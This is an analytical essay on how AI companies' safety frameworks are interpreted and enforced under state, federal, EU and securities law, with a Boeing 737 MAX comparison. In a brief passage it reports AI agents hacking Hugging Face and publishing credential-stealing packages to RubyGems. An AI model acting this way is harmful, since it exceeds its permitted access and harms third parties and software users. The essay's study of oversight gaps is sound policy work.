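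A company has a weaker claim than an agency to deference when it interprets its own rules. Four justices in *Kisor* explained deference by presuming that Congress wants the agency to resolve ambiguities in its rules. No legislature has clearly given an AI company that role. Federal agencies also usually invite public comment before they adopt a binding rule, while a company writes its framework alone and may profit from a lenient reading. Contract law often resolves an ambiguity against whoever drafted the text.

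The company has some good arguments for giving weight to its own interpretation. The same four justices thought that a rule's author is better placed to reconstruct what the rule originally meant, and that is at least as true of a company interpreting its own framework. California left the contents of frameworks almost entirely to developers, so a company could argue that the state left the meaning to them too. Courts are also reluctant to penalise anyone under wording that gave no fair warning. These are reasons to listen carefully to the company's explanation, especially if it recorded that explanation before the dispute, but not to treat it as binding.

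### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but the developer can choose the thresholds. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

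The act bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The separate duty to comply has no such exception. Suppose a company honestly and reasonably misreads a clause, leaves out a safeguard and announces that it has complied. The announcement would be lawful, but the company could still owe a penalty for the missing safeguard. A court would have to decide what the clause required.

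Only the state's attorney general can seek that penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The act adds few investigative powers to the general ones the attorney general already has. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, points out that the state office that receives safety incident reports cannot use the act to require a technical investigation. Developers must send this office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report. Employees who work on these risks can report concerns to the attorney general, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that they can sue if the company retaliates.

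Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to the bill's opponents by removing the independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million, and adding the good-faith exception.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's law with a few useful changes. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, rather than how it "approaches" them, as in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. The biggest difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can issue rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements.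 The office could therefore settle some questions of meaning before a dispute arises, which nobody in California has clear authority to do.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the only one of the three laws that requires yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation.

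Since compliance includes following the framework, the auditor will have to interpret it. This goes beyond Anthropic's own yearly review, which covers procedure and doesn't have to be published. Under the Illinois bill, a company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, but the bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this rules out an auditor that also sells the company's products. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company could pass every year by following a very weak one.

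### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, under which it writes a safety framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision and can cancel or change a fine.

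The code calls for "purposive interpretation", a rule that American frameworks lack. It means reading a commitment in light of its purpose, which here is to assess and reduce severe risks. This would make narrow literal readings harder to defend, such as the one under which Anthropic's November finding triggers no outside review.

Companies are still the first to interpret the rules. The act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but legislators defined the term for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. It covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so the hacking of Hugging Face might not count. The Commission's guidelines fill part of this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches.

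OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about the duty to report may partly explain why. It is also unclear how far the act covers models a company uses only internally, although one such model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

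| Law | Who can challenge the company's reading | Evidence they can demand | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | Required documents and incident reports, plus whatever general investigative powers allow | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Attorney general, and a state office that can issue rules | Much the same, though the office can consider requiring more | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
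| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Attorney general and the independent auditor | The auditor can see unredacted material | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, and access to the model for testing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The California attorney general might count several violations, since the act does not specify whether each model or each day is a separate one. Even so, a company that expected to earn more than a few million dollars from an early release would have little financial reason to wait, and would probably worry more about bad publicity.

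### Enforcement so far

No attorney general appears to have brought a public case under these laws, although the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex gave California's attorney general a clear opportunity to do so.

The most active American regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has relied on a much older consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). It has not announced any finding against either company.

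The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency considers how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim, rather than deferring to the company's interpretation. If the claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. So if a company privately gave a public safety promise a narrow meaning, its sincerity would be little defense.

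But the claim must also be likely to affect consumers' choices, and very few people choose a chatbot because of a clause about long-range autonomy. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

The European Commission has moved more slowly than its powers allow. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. If it does, the scope of the exemption may become the first major question of interpretation to reach the EU's courts.

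### What a listed company has to tell investors

Anthropic's stock market listing created another check, though not one designed for AI safety. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially misleading statement in the registration documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The chief executive and most of the directors must sign those documents and can be personally liable. Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, don't have to name the people who approved them.

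Two court decisions give companies reason to describe their determinations carefully. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that says "We believe our models are below the threshold" could therefore mislead investors if its own estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. In a 2021 case about Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. This may help explain why Anthropic went so quickly in its filings from warning that it might meet a threshold to disclosing that it had.

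Securities law protects people who buy shares, though, not people whom a model might harm. A company must be accurate about matters a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors probably care a lot about faster AI research and much less about a small increase in the risk of a biological attack. The Supreme Court also held in 2024 that silence violates the main rule against misleading investors only if it makes another statement misleading.

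The protection also weakens after the initial offering. Federal law then shields many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, and one route to Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a forecast. Investors who sue usually can't obtain internal documents until a judge rules that their complaint can proceed. Companies without listed shares generally don't have to file such public reports.

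### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups discover problems and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on conduct that bothers nobody and still miss many violations.

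California's law relies almost entirely on published documents, incident reports and employees who come forward, rather than routine inspections. New York's is similar, although its new office could move towards inspection. Illinois adds a yearly review but leaves it to a private auditor, while the European Commission can inspect models without waiting for a complaint. The FTC and the Commission both seem to have reacted to incidents, and investors generally sue after a share price falls.

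Fire alarms work reasonably well for banned users, who know they have been banned. They work much less well for thresholds, because people outside the company may never learn that it chose a lenient reading. The Midas Project could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had disclosed its interpretation in the system card. The alarm might also come only after a catastrophe.

The case against patrols, or routine inspections, is also weaker for AI companies. A handful of developers make a few determinations a year, so a small expert staff could examine all of them without having to sample.

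### The Boeing 737 MAX

Inspection achieves little if the inspector depends on the company to explain what matters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new aircraft, but it lets selected Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It could push the plane's nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings activated MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

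Certification had depended partly on a judgment much like deciding whether an AI model has reached a threshold. Boeing had to classify how serious a malfunction of the software would be, and a "catastrophic" rating would have required stronger protection against a single failure. Boeing chose a lower rating because it assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. The House transportation committee found in its 2020 report that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

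Boeing also made the software more powerful during development, and an FAA official who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation is not always a mistake. But on the MAX, the FAA no longer knew enough to question the work it had delegated. The risk is greater under the state AI laws, because an attorney general has to start from the company's thresholds and cannot stop a release in advance. The FAA had its own definition of a catastrophic failure and could refuse to certify the plane.

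An Illinois auditor could make the same mistake by relying on the company's testers to explain which results matter. A clean audit might then reassure the public more than it should. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) warn that private governance can produce "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make a company's conduct look legitimate without serving the public.

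After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for a government to approve the auditors. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would license and oversee them, though developers would still choose which one to hire.

### Whether liability makes frameworks vaguer

The main argument against enforcing frameworks is that enforcement penalizes companies for making specific promises. A company can break a promise to run a particular test, but it can hardly break a promise to do "appropriate" testing. SB 53 strengthens the incentive to be vague because it makes a company's commitments enforceable without requiring them to be precise.

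Some evidence suggests that companies respond this way. Anthropic, for example, wrote a much thinner compliance document alongside its main policy. In version 3.4 of the main policy, Anthropic calls that policy "voluntary" and says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it.

The separation may not fully protect the main policy. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. An attorney general could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits this definition, whatever Anthropic calls it. The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies to every document a company publishes.

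The timing does not fit the argument very well either. Anthropic began moving towards general standards in October 2024, almost a year before SB 53 became law. However, California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill only weeks before that move began, and Anthropic may have expected regulation eventually.

Kisor similarly argued that deference encourages agencies to write vague rules and choose the meaning later. Four justices replied that no real evidence supported this and that agencies have strong incentives to be clear. Their reply is less convincing for AI companies. An agency needs clear rules because it wants other people to follow them, whereas a company's framework mostly restricts the company itself.

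Liability therefore probably encourages some vagueness, but removing liability would also remove the main legal reason to keep a specific promise. Requiring a minimum level of detail would be better. New York's law already requires a framework that describes matters "in detail", and the new office could use its rulemaking power to define that phrase. It could require companies to give, for each threshold, an example of a test result that would meet it and one that would not.
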